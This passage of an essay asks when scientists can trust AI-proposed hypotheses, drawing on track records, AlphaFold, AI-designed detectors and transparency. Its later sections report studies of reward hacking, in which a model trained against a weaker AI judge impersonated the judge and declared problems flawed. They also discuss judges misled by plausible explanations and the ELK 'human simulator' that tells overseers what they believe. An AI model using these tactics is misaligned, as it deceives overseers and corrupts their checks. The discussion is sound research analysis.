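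Durán denies that this record justifies anyone in believing that a particular person is a criminal, because nothing in the network connects with what is known about crime. Durán is right, and the problem is also visible in the record, since the score measured only how well the network separated these two piles of photographs. If the piles differed in some way unrelated to crime, such as where the photographs came from, the network could score just as well by detecting that difference. A good record in one place may also not carry over to another. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors.

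Durán concedes that these indicators can conflict and that there is no rule for weighing them. An overseer can use them to decide what to ask about a system, but not to decide how many good answers are enough.

### When intuition deserves trust

Psychologists have studied the same problem in people. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of judgment, while Gary Klein studied experts who decide well under pressure. They expected to disagree when they began their joint article, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), but found that they mostly agreed.

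In one of their examples, nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't say how. Interviewers who took them through particular cases found a range of cues, some of them missing from the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs in adults. Kahneman, by contrast, assessed candidates for officer training as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, and felt he knew each one well enough to predict their performance. Results from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but his feeling of certainty persisted.

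Kahneman and Klein conclude that the quality of an intuition depends on whether the environment is regular enough to be predictable and whether the person has had the opportunity to learn its regularities, which usually takes long practice with prompt and clear feedback. The person's confidence is a poor guide to the intuition's quality. An AI system's expressions of confidence deserve the same suspicion until someone has compared them with its results.

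Some sciences meet both conditions. Proteins obey the same chemistry in every laboratory, and by 2020 experimenters had deposited about 170,000 structures in a public data bank. In formal mathematics, a proof checker accepts or rejects every attempt. Weather is chaotic, but the same physics governs it every day, and forecasters soon learn whether they were right. The robots at Argonne give their system feedback on each batch of materials. Drug research meets the conditions only in part. A laboratory can quickly find out whether a compound kills bacteria in a dish, but whether it cures patients depends on bodies that vary widely, and the answer takes years. Large earthquakes are too rare to provide much practice, and the preservative's effects would take 30 years to appear.

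A network in training needs quick feedback less than a nurse does, because it can learn in weeks from results that took people decades to collect. But those results are seldom a fair sample. Scientists publish successes more readily than failures, and a network that has been trained on few failures will be bad at predicting them. Slow feedback is still a problem after training, because a system's new predictions could be wrong for years before anyone noticed.

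### AlphaFold and the process around it

AlphaFold is the strongest case for the track-record view. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and AlphaFold predicts that shape from the order of the amino acids. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (Rathkopf, 2026) examines AlphaFold 3, which generates structures by starting from random noise and removing it step by step.

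This method characteristically makes errors on intrinsically disordered regions, which are stretches of protein with no stable shape. AlphaFold 3 sometimes predicts a compact shape for them. Rathkopf calls such errors hallucinations, meaning misrepresentations that come from how the model generates its output, not from mistakes in its data. Rathkopf argues that better training will never remove them all. There are about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences of 100 amino acids, and no realistic amount of data could settle which outputs are right for that many sequences.

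AlphaFold's designers dealt with the problem at several stages. They trained the model partly on structures from an earlier program that draws disordered regions as long, loose loops. This greatly reduced the hallucinations but did not end them. The system also produces many candidate structures for each protein and ranks them, using rules from chemistry and a separate part of the network that learned to predict how far a candidate would differ from the structure found by experiment. One rule lowers the rank of candidates in which atoms from different chains overlap. Another favours candidates that leave more of the protein exposed to the surrounding liquid, as disordered regions usually are. The top-ranked structure comes with a confidence score for the neighbourhood of each atom, so a biologist can rely on some parts of it and distrust others.

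The team then tested these safeguards on data not used to train the model. The ranking's choice became more accurate as the number of candidates grew, and low confidence scores did identify disordered regions. These tests avoid Roxanne's mistake because they could have shown that the scores were unreliable.

Rathkopf concludes that the whole workflow is reliable, not the model, which still hallucinates. The philosopher Ramón Alvarado objects that rigorous work requires knowing how and why a system fails, which deep networks rarely allow. Rathkopf answers that it is enough to know the conditions in which errors occur and to know enough about proteins to catch them. Where scientists lack such knowledge of their subject, Rathkopf thinks a reliable workflow may be impossible to build.

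This puts Rathkopf at odds with Duede, who coined the phrase "brute inductivism" for trust that rests only on past performance. Rathkopf agrees that a track record alone is not enough, but does not accept Duede's view that AI belongs only to discovery. Discovery and justification are often intertwined, because scientists decide which hints to follow partly by judging how reliable the source is. Removing errors is also not separate from gathering positive evidence, at least for a reliabilist, because a process that discards more of its mistakes is more reliable, and its remaining results are therefore better justified.

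Duede could answer that comparing predictions with experimental structures is ordinary testing. That is true, but the tests were of other proteins. The two views differ on whether success with thousands of proteins can justify a belief about one that nobody has examined. In AlphaFold's case, it seems unreasonable to deny that it can, at least when the protein is similar to those tested and the region has a high confidence score.

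A record can also support a set of outputs without supporting any one of them. Rathkopf's other case is SEEDS, an AI system that takes a few conventional weather forecasts and generates hundreds more, typically 512. A single forecast may describe an impossible state of the atmosphere, such as temperatures and pressures that cannot occur together, and nobody can screen for every such fault. But each forecast has very little effect on the combined result. The chance of rain is not necessarily 30% just because 30 out of 100 forecasts show rain, so SEEDS's developers had to correct its biases and check the resulting probabilities against past weather that they had kept out of training.

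### Knowledge that nobody has

AlphaFold has now predicted more than 200 million structures, far more than anyone could check by experiment, and many biologists use them as they would use measured ones. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* argues that these predictions can be scientific knowledge, and that accepting this forces philosophers to give up something else. Three claims each look plausible:

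1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
2. An unconfirmed prediction is scientific knowledge only if it follows from a theory, law or mechanism that is also scientific knowledge.
3. Scientific knowledge cannot be completely inaccessible to human beings.

No human knows what principle, if any, AlphaFold uses to predict a protein's shape from its sequence. If its predictions are knowledge and depend on such a principle, then science contains knowledge that no person has. The paper accepts that this would follow but denies that science contains such knowledge.

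The paper keeps the second claim because it also treats a track record alone as inadequate. Someone who knows that only one lottery ticket in a million wins still doesn't know that their own ticket will lose. A "science guru" who had correctly predicted great discoveries would not deserve a Nobel Prize for the next prediction. AlphaFold is supposed to be different because it has learned a principle of folding from the data. The paper uses the philosopher Alexander Bird's view that scientific knowledge belongs to science as an institution to explain how science could know a principle that no scientist knows. On Bird's account, knowledge must take the form of claims, have gone through procedures that filter out falsehoods, and feed into further research.

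The argument is weakest when applied to the hidden principle. Accurate predictions do not show that there is one, and the paper acknowledges that AlphaFold may rely on shortcuts unlike anything in real folding. Even if the network contains a principle, nobody has been able to state it as a claim or check it, so it hardly satisfies Bird's conditions. The predicted structures satisfy them much better, because people can read them and use the confidence scores to help filter them, and drug researchers build on them.

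An overseer can largely ignore whether the predictions count as knowledge. Someone with a lottery ticket may not know that it will lose, but would still be foolish to spend the winnings in advance. Similarly, a biologist with good reason to think a predicted structure is 95% likely to be right can decide whether that is enough for the purpose.

### How long a record has to be

AlphaFold's designers could test it against thousands of known structures. Most systems that propose hypotheses have much shorter records. Suppose the first three compounds from the laboratory's list all work, and the experiments make no errors. If the network's true hit rate is *p*, the chance of three successes in a row is *p*³, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.37. The usual statistical standard rules out only hit rates that would make this result less than 5% likely, so the network could still be wrong nearly two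 times out of three.

After *n* successes and no failures, the lowest hit rate that remains possible by this standard is 0.05 raised to the power 1/*n*:

| Successes in a row | Lowest hit rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

It takes 29 straight successes to show that a source is right more than 90% of the time. If one test fails, it takes 45 successes in 46 tests. These numbers hold only if the tests are independent, so successes with 29 near-copies of the same molecule would be much weaker evidence.

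These figures are lower limits, not best guesses. Someone who initially treated every hit rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely would, after three successes, give the next compound an 80% chance of working. But few chemists would start with that assumption, because most candidate drugs fail. The record may also have drawn attention only because it was good. Out of 100 systems with a true hit rate of 37%, about five will start with three successes, and those are the ones their makers will advertise.

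A much shorter record is enough to justify further testing. If compounds chosen at random work 1% of the time, two or more successes in 20 tests would happen by luck less than 2% of the time. With two successes, the laboratory would have good reason to keep working through the list, even though the other 18 compounds had failed.

A hit rate also treats all mistakes as equal. Durán notes that Humphreys worried about errors too rare to affect a system's statistics but serious enough to destroy trust in it. If one of the network's failures is a compound that does nothing and another is a potent poison, both lower the hit rate by the same amount. An overseer who plans to act on the hypotheses therefore has to look at what the failures were.

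### Which record counts

Suppose the network's record grows to 200 compounds. Of the 180 that resembled known antibiotics, 72 worked, and of the 20 that resembled none of them, only one did. The overall hit rate is 36.5%. But if the next compound looks like no known antibiotic, the relevant rate seems to be 5%, and with only 20 tests, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.3% to 22%.

This is the reference class problem, which arises because one case belongs to many classes, each with its own success rate. Reliabilists call their version the generality problem. In an example by Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, Smith looks out of the window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe there is a maple tree near his house. The process that produced his belief can be classed as vision, as vision in good light, or as the recognition of maples on sunny afternoons. Goldman's principle cannot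 be applied to his belief until someone decides which of these types of process has to be reliable.

Beebe proposed starting with the general procedure and narrowing it until no further relevant factor would change the success rate. Under this proposal, a laboratory should separate familiar compounds from unfamiliar ones, since their hit rates differ, but should not separate out compounds tested on Mondays. Critics replied that the narrowing may go on until the class contains only the belief in question, so that the success rate is 100% if the belief is true and 0% if it is false. A laboratory can avoid this by choosing its categories before it sees the results and keeping them large enough to measure, but this is a convention, and two sensible laboratories could choose differently.

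Goldman thought people can often manage without an exact answer. Someone who watches a friend sink more than 80% of her basketball shots can tell that her technique is reliable without being able to describe it, as long as she keeps shooting from the same places. The problem also affects human experts, since a chemist's overall record may be a poor guide to their hunches about an unfamiliar class of molecule. AlphaFold's local scores help because researchers can use them to sort its predictions into more and less reliable groups and check each group separately.

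Track records also go out of date. Philosophers have noted that weather forecasts are more reliable now than they were 20 years ago, so it is unclear what period a reliabilist should count. The problem is worse for AI because a company may replace a model just as its users have learned where it goes wrong. The replacement can be better overall and still fail in new ways. AlphaFold 3 covered more kinds of molecule than AlphaFold 2, but its new method of generating structures introduced a risk of hallucination that users could not have learned about from AlphaFold 2's record.

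### Hypotheses unlike any before

A track record is often less informative about the hypotheses scientists most want, because these tend to be the least like those already in the record. For example, a compound that closely resembles penicillin has a good chance of killing bacteria, but resistant bacteria may already have a defence against it, so scientists also need compounds that are less familiar.

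Rathkopf describes how this can undermine efforts to screen out errors. Some machine-learning researchers proposed discarding a model's output if its prediction varied unusually widely during generation. In their tests, this removed 95% of hallucinations and kept most normal outputs. But they defined a hallucination as an output unlike the training data, and a scientific discovery may also be unlike the training data. Rathkopf argues that outputs should be judged against the world rather than the data, though when a hypothesis is really new, nobody yet knows whether it matches the world.

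One reply is to measure how well a system performs on new cases. Engineers can leave an entire family of compounds out of the training data and see how well the network ranks them. Protein researchers have run a similar test since 1994 through CASP, a contest in which teams predict structures that experimenters have not yet published. Such tests can't show how a system would perform on cases unlike anything people have studied, but the laboratory may still find it worthwhile to test a few of those.

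Srinivasa Ramanujan's career suggests that novelty is only part of the difficulty. Ramanujan, a largely self-taught Indian mathematician, recorded almost 3,900 results in his notebooks, mostly identities and equations and mostly without proof. Many looked unlike anything other mathematicians had seen, but nearly all have turned out to be right. If a track record alone can justify believing anyone's unproved identities, it can justify believing Ramanujan's.

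In 1913 he also wrote to the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy that he had a formula for the number of primes below any given number. He said that up to 100 million it would usually be exact and sometimes be off by 1 or 2, and that the error would stay small however far one counted. The formula is correct to the nearest whole number at 1,000, but it is off by nearly 100 at 100 million, and beyond that the errors have no upper limit.

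Bernhard Riemann had already found essentially the same formula in 1859. Ramanujan went wrong because the distribution of primes depends on the complex zeros of Riemann's zeta function, which he had not studied, and because their effect is slight for the small numbers he could check by hand. Neither his success with identities nor the formula's success with small numbers revealed the error. Hardy and his colleague J. E. Littlewood could see that the claim was wrong because they knew the theory missing from Ramanujan's reasoning.

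## The view that reasons must be given and understood

Some philosophers and scientists think people should not rely on AI without the kind of understanding that let Hardy and Littlewood catch Ramanujan's error. They give three separate arguments: scientists must be able to explain results and catch errors, someone must answer for those results, and AI tools can make researchers overestimate what they know. These arguments have different consequences for an untested hypothesis than for an accepted finding.

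### Explaining results and catching artefacts

Creel was answering philosophers who had largely given up on transparency. Humphreys had advised scientists to stop insisting on it where they could not get it, and to improve their models by trial and error. Creel agrees that a system's record of success matters, but thinks scientists are right to want transparency as well.

On some leading accounts, explaining something means describing the parts of its mechanism and how they affect one another. Someone who sees only a system's inputs and outputs cannot do that. This was one of the worries at the Large Hadron Collider, where a deep network might pick out interesting collisions without giving physicists any insight into new physics.

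Transparency also helps people find artefacts, which are unexpected and unwanted results caused by a problem in the system. Scientists can often verify a computed result only by examining how the computer reached it. This can become hard with climate models, because programmers join separate models of oceans, ice and clouds, and add local fixes, called kludges, that make the combined model run but have no basis in theory. After enough kludges, it is difficult to tell whether a surprising forecast comes from the physics or from a kludge.

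Both concerns are serious when a network's output is itself the finding, but the need for explanation is much less pressing when the output is a hypothesis. If compound 3 kills the bacterium, chemists will want to know why. They can find out which protein the compound attacks by studying the bacterium, without knowing anything about the network, which may have used a cue unrelated to that protein.

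Artefacts can also mislead people about hypotheses, as when useless compounds glowed in the laboratory's experiment. A chemist who knew that the network's scores depended on glowing would have asked for a different experiment. Without that knowledge, the laboratory could still catch the error by running a second kind of experiment on every compound that passed, but this would cost more. Transparency therefore makes testing cheaper, but a laboratory can test without it. The laboratory also still has the 80 compounds it passed over and could test them later. The collider is a harder case because it does not keep the collisions that the sorting procedure rejects, so nobody can go back and test them.

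### Somebody to hold to account

Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, starts from the way scientists depend on one another. In a large collaboration, nobody can check all the work, and many members lack the expertise to check their colleagues' parts even if they had time. The philosopher John Hardwig therefore called the trustworthiness of researchers "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge". Philosophers in this tradition distinguish trust from mere reliance, which can be disappointed but not betrayed, so people can trust only someone who is responsible for what they do. Scientists trust their colleagues not to invent data and to make acceptable choices when trading one risk against another.

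This view allows scientists to rely on instruments as long as somebody understands them. People who cross a bridge trust its engineers, and a biologist who cannot explain how a microscope works can trust its designers. Koskinen argues that this kind of trust isn't possible with deep networks, because their developers don't fully understand how they reach their results, so nobody can take full, informed responsibility for them.

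One of Koskinen's examples is a small, round, brightly coloured patch that researchers designed in 2018. When they put it in a scene, image classifiers labelled the picture a toaster, almost regardless of what else was there, and the reason is still not entirely clear. A scientist would notice if a classifier called a seagull a toaster, but might well miss a subtler mistake. Koskinen thinks that Durán and Formanek's signs of reliability describe scientific practice well but justify only reliance. Koskinen concludes that philosophers have no good account of a science that depends on something nobody can answer for, but does not tell scientists to stop using AI.

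In a note, Koskinen accepts Duede's argument that opacity does no harm when AI only suggests a hypothesis and scientists justify it by other means. The laboratory can therefore test compound 3, and its chemists will be responsible for the experiment.

Even for findings, Koskinen asks for more understanding than responsibility seems to require. Developers can answer for the data they used, the tests they ran and the failures they reported, even though they cannot answer for every step inside a network. Caterina Doglioni, a particle physicist at the University of Manchester, told Malone that her field has "very large review committees that check basically everything that goes on". If such a committee approves a faulty network, its members bear some responsibility. But it may be that nobody could have foreseen the fault, and this matters most when scientists use a network in conditions that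 its tests did not cover.

### Understanding less than one thinks

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett describe several hopes that scientists have for AI. One, which they call the Oracle, is a system that digests the literature and proposes new hypotheses. They warn that even when such tools work well, scientists who trust them may come to believe that they understand more than they do.

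They call one form of this the illusion of explanatory depth. In one experiment, people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon well rated their own understanding of it higher, without any basis. Other studies found that people who searched the internet for explanations mistook access to information for their own knowledge, and that students who answered test questions with AI help overestimated what they knew. A scientist makes a similar mistake by treating a model that predicts well as an explanation.

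Another form is the illusion of exploratory breadth, in which scientists believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis but are exploring only those that suit their tools. Something like this happened when online studies became popular in social science. Questionnaires are easy to put online, so they became more common than measurements of behaviour. Messeri and Crockett compare the result to a field planted with a single crop, which is efficient but vulnerable to disease.

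Most of these experiments did not involve working scientists, so the claim about science is partly a forecast. But this argument applies to hypotheses more directly than the other two do. Even if the laboratory tests every compound on its list without error, those tests cannot reveal what the list leaves out. The network can rank only compounds, so it will never propose that a virus might kill the bacterium better than any drug, or that the hospital's infections come from a contaminated sink.

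Understanding the network would not solve this problem either, because the laboratory would still have only compounds to test even if the engineers could explain every score perfectly. Messeri and Crockett recommend teams whose members have different training and backgrounds, which is a more sensible remedy. Their argument is a good reason to spend part of a research budget on ideas from elsewhere, whether or not researchers find that AI-generated ideas are narrower, but it does not justify rejecting number 3 because nobody can explain its score.

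### Detectors that no physicist would have drawn

Some of the best evidence about what understanding adds comes from AI-designed physics experiments. The LIGO observatory detects gravitational waves, which are ripples in space-time from events such as black hole collisions. At each of its two sites, laser light travels along two four-kilometre arms set at right angles, and a passing wave changes the length of one arm by less than the width of a proton. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) describes a program called Urania that searched for better detector layouts.

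Ten mirrors and beamsplitters (which divide a beam of light in two) can be laid out in more than 100 million ways. The physicists could not try them one by one, so they built a template that contains a vast number of layouts. It is a grid of cells, each with a beamsplitter surrounded by four mirrors. Making a mirror perfectly transparent has the same effect as removing it, so a program can change the layout gradually by adjusting numbers. A grid of nine cells has up to 187 adjustable numbers, and one of 25 cells has 463.

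Urania started with a pool of thousands of designs, many of them random. It repeatedly selected one, with better designs more likely to be chosen, and made small random changes to its settings. It then adjusted the settings step by step to reduce the noise that a physics simulator predicted at 100 frequencies, with penalties for dangerous amounts of laser power. If the new version was better, it replaced the old one. Meanwhile, other routines removed parts that made no difference and added the simpler designs to the pool. The search took about 1.5 million processor-hours.

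For comparison, the physicists used Voyager, a next-generation LIGO design by human experts. They also tuned more than 50 of Voyager's settings for each type of signal, so that a new design could not win through better settings alone. More than 50 designs beat the tuned version in simulation. The largest gains in sensitivity were:

| Target | Frequencies (Hz) | Gain over original Voyager | Gain over tuned Voyager |
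|---|---|---|---|
| General use | 20–5,000 | 6.8 times | 4.2 times |
| Black holes from the earliest stars | 10–30 | 9.5 times | 2.2 times |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 | 5.0 times | 4.0 times |
| Aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 | 9.0 times | 5.3 times |

The average gains were smaller, for example 1.6 times for supernovae and 4.1 times for the aftermath of mergers. But a detector that is 4.1 times as sensitive can observe events 4.1 times as far away. The volume of space within reach grows with the cube of that distance, so the detector could observe about 69 times as many mergers.

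Urania has no learned intuition of the kind behind the laboratory's ranked list. Its search rules are known, the simulator uses established physics, and anyone can recompute how well a design should perform. Yet the designs baffled experts. Unlike the list, they raise the question of whether people need to understand why a hypothesis would be true even when they know exactly how a computer arrived at it.

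In Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, Rana Adhikari of the California Institute of Technology recalls that the first designs looked like "alien things" with no sense of symmetry or beauty. To make sense of them, the physicists made each part as transparent or as opaque as possible and kept the setting if it barely affected the design's sensitivity. This removed most of the clutter, and they matched much of what remained to known physics.

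Most of the designs they examined shine a separate laser into each arm from the side, instead of splitting one beam between the two arms as LIGO does. The general-purpose design also sends light around an extra three-kilometre loop before it reaches the detector. After months of work, Adhikari's team realised that the loop probably reduces quantum noise by a method that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried. In the supernova design, light pushes on mirrors weighing only ten grams, which amplifies the signal about a thousandfold and the noise much less. The physicists recognised this as a new version of a known effect.

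The design for observing the aftermath of mergers was the least intuitive of the three they explained. They gave up half its sensitivity to make it simpler. If that loss applied across the whole frequency range, the simpler detector would observe an eighth as many mergers as the original.

The physicists have given different accounts of how much they understood. In 2023 Krenn and colleagues wrote that they could "conceptualize" the designs, but Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, report that half a year of analysis did not reveal the "underlying big picture". Both statements can be true, because the group explained the main parts of three designs but did not find a general principle that a physicist could use to draw the next one.

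The search also produced artefacts. When the physicists scored designs at fewer than 100 frequencies, Urania found layouts that were extremely sensitive at exactly those frequencies and nowhere else. Scoring more frequencies solved that problem. Some simplified designs then turned out to have far too much thermal noise, which comes from tiny random motions in the mirror coatings. The physicists raised the minimum length of the light paths from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and optimised the designs again. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design* lists other sources of noise still missing from the model, including the mirrors' suspensions and the controls that keep them aligned, and warns that adding them may change which designs are best. The simulator cannot detect a problem that its programmers left out. A physicist who understands how a design works has a better chance of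 knowing which omissions would ruin it.

How much an overseer should insist on understanding a hypothesis before testing it depends largely on how much time and money the test takes. Nobody has built any of these detectors. LIGO took more than 20 years from the start of construction to its first detection, so spending half a year trying to understand a design before committing to it would add little delay. There is less reason to wait with a tabletop experiment, which takes far less time and money. Other software from Krenn's group proposed a new way to entangle two photons that had never interacted, so that they share a single quantum state. Krenn told Quanta Magazine, "I was convinced that it must be wrong." A separate mathematical analysis showed that it should work, and in December 2024 a team in China reported that it did.

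### Understanding as a goal for machines

Krenn and Champion want the designers of AI scientists to make understanding an explicit goal. They imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the result of every experiment in particle physics and chemistry. It would transform technology, but scientists would still want to know how it arrived at its answers.

Designers who want to aim a program at understanding need a definition of understanding. Krenn and Champion use one from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, who hold that scientists can understand a phenomenon if they have a theory whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without exact calculation. By this standard, a physicist who understands a detector can tell roughly what heavier mirrors would do before running the simulator.

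This idea led Krenn's group to write Theseus, a program that represents quantum experiments as networks of points and lines and removes every line it can. Scientific American reports that the group needed days or even weeks to understand the designs of an earlier program, Melvin, but could make sense of Theseus's almost immediately. In one case they saw why a solution worked and extended it to more complex quantum states. Being able to extend the solution is better evidence that they understood it than a feeling of insight would be.

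The detectors were harder to simplify. For such cases, Krenn and Champion propose a "Teacher AI" that would explain discoveries, answer questions and set exercises. They point out that people learn what a colleague knows by talking, not by examining the colleague's neurons. But a fluent teacher could also create the illusion of explanatory depth that Messeri and Crockett describe. Exercises would guard against this only if students had to predict the results of new cases and somebody checked their answers against a simulator or an experiment. Krenn and Champion admit that their own teaching-based test of understanding cannot be used on a large scale, and they leave open whether a computer could measure understanding in some other way.

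### Whether human intuition is any better

The most serious objection to this view is that human intuition is opaque too, as Polanyi emphasised, and science has always used it. Zerilli and colleagues argue that people demand more transparency from automated decisions than any human decision-maker could provide. The philosopher Andy Clark observes that people rely on their memories without monitoring how memory works. If a laboratory will test a senior chemist's hunch without asking for reasons, it seems inconsistent to require reasons for a network's hypothesis.

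Koskinen replies that science does not usually accept anyone's hunch as justification. The chemist has to produce public evidence that other people can scrutinise, but when a network's output serves as a finding, there may be no such independent evidence. This is a good answer about findings, but the objection still holds for hypotheses. A chemist's hunch and a network's score can both be worth testing without reasons, provided each has a reasonable chance of success.

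The answer is incomplete even for findings, because some sciences accept trained perception as data. A taxonomist may identify an insect by eye, and a pathologist may grade a tumour the same way. Researchers can check such judgments by asking a second expert to classify the same specimens independently and measuring how often the two agree. They can check a network's judgments with the same procedure.

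Defenders of human intuition can also point to the chemist's training. Colleagues had much the same education, which helps them anticipate the chemist's mistakes. Similarly, historians know how memory fails, so they do not accept recollections unquestioningly. A neural network's mistakes can be harder to anticipate. Few people would have expected a coloured patch to make a network label other objects as toasters. Human intuition therefore has a real advantage, though it shrinks as researchers learn how networks fail. However, people with the same training also tend to miss the same things. Aephraim Steinberg, a physicist at the University of Toronto, told Quanta Magazine that anything new the AI finds for LIGO is something "thousands of people failed to do".

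Colleagues can also question the chemist, which matters, but people are often wrong about their own reasons, like the subjects who named the wrong syllables in Lazarus and McCleary's experiment. Questioning is useful mainly because it produces claims that others can check, as when interviewers drew a list of signs of infection from the neonatal nurses. A language model can answer questions too, so the ability to answer does not separate humans from machines. The answers should be judged by how well they match the process that produced the hypothesis.

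Finally, the chemist has a stake in being right, because a scientist who fakes a result can lose a career. An AI system has no such stake. This difference is real, and it supports Koskinen's claim that people can only rely on such systems. But a stake mostly discourages fraud and carelessness. It does little to make an honest hunch more accurate. Kahneman's assessments of officer candidates were sincere but almost worthless. Scientists may also be tempted to exaggerate to advance their careers, which is why their colleagues ask who paid for a study and what its authors stood to gain. An AI system has no salary or reputation, but its training rewarded some outputs over others and may not have favoured true ones.

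## The view that the system's incentives must be checked too

How much this matters depends on what the training rewarded. The network that ranked the laboratory's compounds was trained to predict the results of past experiments. A language model that proposes hypotheses in prose usually goes through a further stage, in which people or other AI systems rate its answers and a program adjusts its weights to make highly rated answers more common. This stage favours true answers if the raters can tell them from false ones, and otherwise favours whatever the raters find convincing.

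On this view, an overseer should find out what a system's training rewarded before counting its record or its reasons as evidence for a hypothesis. A system that has learned to please its judges will give convincing reasons for true and false hypotheses alike. Its record may also be excellent, because pleasing the judges required being right on questions they could check. On questions they could not check, a wrong answer could please them too. A model might even deliberately steer research towards its own ends, but the problem arises even if it does not.

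### Training that rewards approval

Reward hacking occurs when a model earns more reward without doing its task any better. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) observed it at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a language model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The judge voted eight times on whether each solution's final answer was right, and the reward was the share of favourable votes. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the model's accuracy.

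Accuracy rose at first and then fell, while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to insert remarks impersonating the judge or a critic, adopt an authoritative tone, and declare problems flawed. About 30% of the way through training, the impersonation appeared in about 90% of its solutions. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. AI judges can also miss more obvious faults. In one training run described in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), the judge accepted 97% of the wrong answers that were cut off at the length limit.

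Rewarding a system for approval makes judges easier to mislead, but they are easy to mislead even without such training. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports a test of 14 AI judges. When a wrong answer came with an ordinary, plausible explanation, the share of wrong answers that the judges rejected fell by 12.7 percentage points on average. Explanations written to persuade lowered it by about the same amount, 12.5 points. (Two of the judges rejected more wrong answers instead.) So it isn't enough for an overseer to establish that a system has no motive to deceive.

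### What a good record cannot distinguish

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano called information *inaccessible* if a system may use it but nobody has a straightforward way to train the system to report it. Information is accessible if people can check it themselves, or if a model trained on things they can check also learns to report it correctly.

*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* illustrates the idea with a world that has machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. People there train a network on a few hundred days of observations, and it accurately predicts the planets' motions many days ahead. They can check each prediction by looking at the sky, but they have no comparable way to check an explanation of the motions. They therefore cannot simply reward the network for giving the right explanation.

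*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, turned this into a research problem. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery too complicated for people to operate. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera would show under a given plan for the machinery, and the system chooses a plan whose predicted footage looks good to people. But a plan could also produce good footage by tampering with the camera after a thief has taken the diamond. The predictor must represent the tampering somehow, or it could not have predicted the footage.

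The obvious remedy is to add a second part, the reporter, that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can train it on simple cases in which they are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce. The *direct translator* puts the predictor's representation of the vault into human terms. The *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that as its answer. Both give the same answers in the simple cases, so the training does not favor either one. If the people who label the cases make mistakes, the human simulator even scores higher, because it reproduces the mistakes. When the camera shows a diamond that is no longer there, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes".

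This objection applies even to a perfect track record. Suppose a system has answered 1,000 questions about liver disease, and specialists have checked every answer and found it right. By the usual statistical standard, that rules out an accuracy below 99.7% on questions of the same kind. But a human simulator would have the same record, and on a question the specialists can't check, it would give the answer they already believe or would believe after seeing the evidence.

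Christiano and colleagues consider using AI assistants to speed up science until people understand enough to check the harder questions. The problem they raise is that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, may be "more efficient than science". They compare a more powerful successor to AlphaFold with a model that could also break down and explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The second might cost far more to train, so biology's best knowledge could end up consisting of networks about which people understood nothing except that the predictions were good.

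All of this is worst-case reasoning. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method as soon as someone can describe a plausible way it could fail, so they have shown that training could produce a human simulator, but not that it usually does. An overseer who has no evidence either way should still discount a system's record on checkable questions when judging its answers to uncheckable ones, though nobody has measured how large the discount should be.

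### A debate about one gene

One response is to make more questions checkable. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a weaker judge, and training rewards the winner. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes the hope that every answer people rely on is ultimately based on something a human fully understood.

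Suppose an AI system proposes that a gene, G, drives liver scarring. One copy of the system, the proposer, defends the hypothesis to a judge, a doctor who knows little genetics. Another copy, the critic, earns a reward if the judge rejects the hypothesis.

The critic begins with a challenge: G is active in scarred livers because scarring switches it on, so it is a result and not a cause. The proposer answers by splitting the hypothesis into subclaims that together would support it:

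1. In mice, G becomes more active before any scars form.
2. Switching G off in mice reduces scarring.
3. G works the same way in people.

The critic picks the subclaim that looks weakest, say the one about timing, and the debate continues on that alone. The proposer splits it again, into the claims that G was twice as active as normal in week 2 and that the first scars appeared in week 4. The critic disputes the week 2 figure. The doctor now only has to read a table of measurements. This is a judgment at a *leaf*, the end of a branch where no more splitting is necessary. If the table shows the doubling, the proposer wins the debate, and otherwise the critic does.

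The doctor has not examined the other branches, but the verdict still has some value because the critic could have attacked any of them. Over thousands of debates, a proposer with one flawed branch should lose. In an idealised mathematical version, a judge who can do only quick calculations can settle questions that would take vastly longer to work out, provided both debaters play perfectly.

Now suppose the critic attacks the subclaim about people. A clinical trial would take years, so the proposer argues instead that the pattern of activity around G resembles cases it has learned from, in which the gene turned out to drive scarring in patients. The critic asks which cases and how they are similar. The proposer can name a few, but each similarity is weak, and its judgment came from weights shaped by thousands of examples. The claim of resemblance cannot be split any further, and the doctor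 has no way to judge it.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano wrote that there are broadly two ways to know something, by reasoning step by step and by learning from data, and that debate focuses on the first. They thought experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can write out an argument for it that a layperson could check at every step. Knowledge that experts can't spell out this way is tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense.

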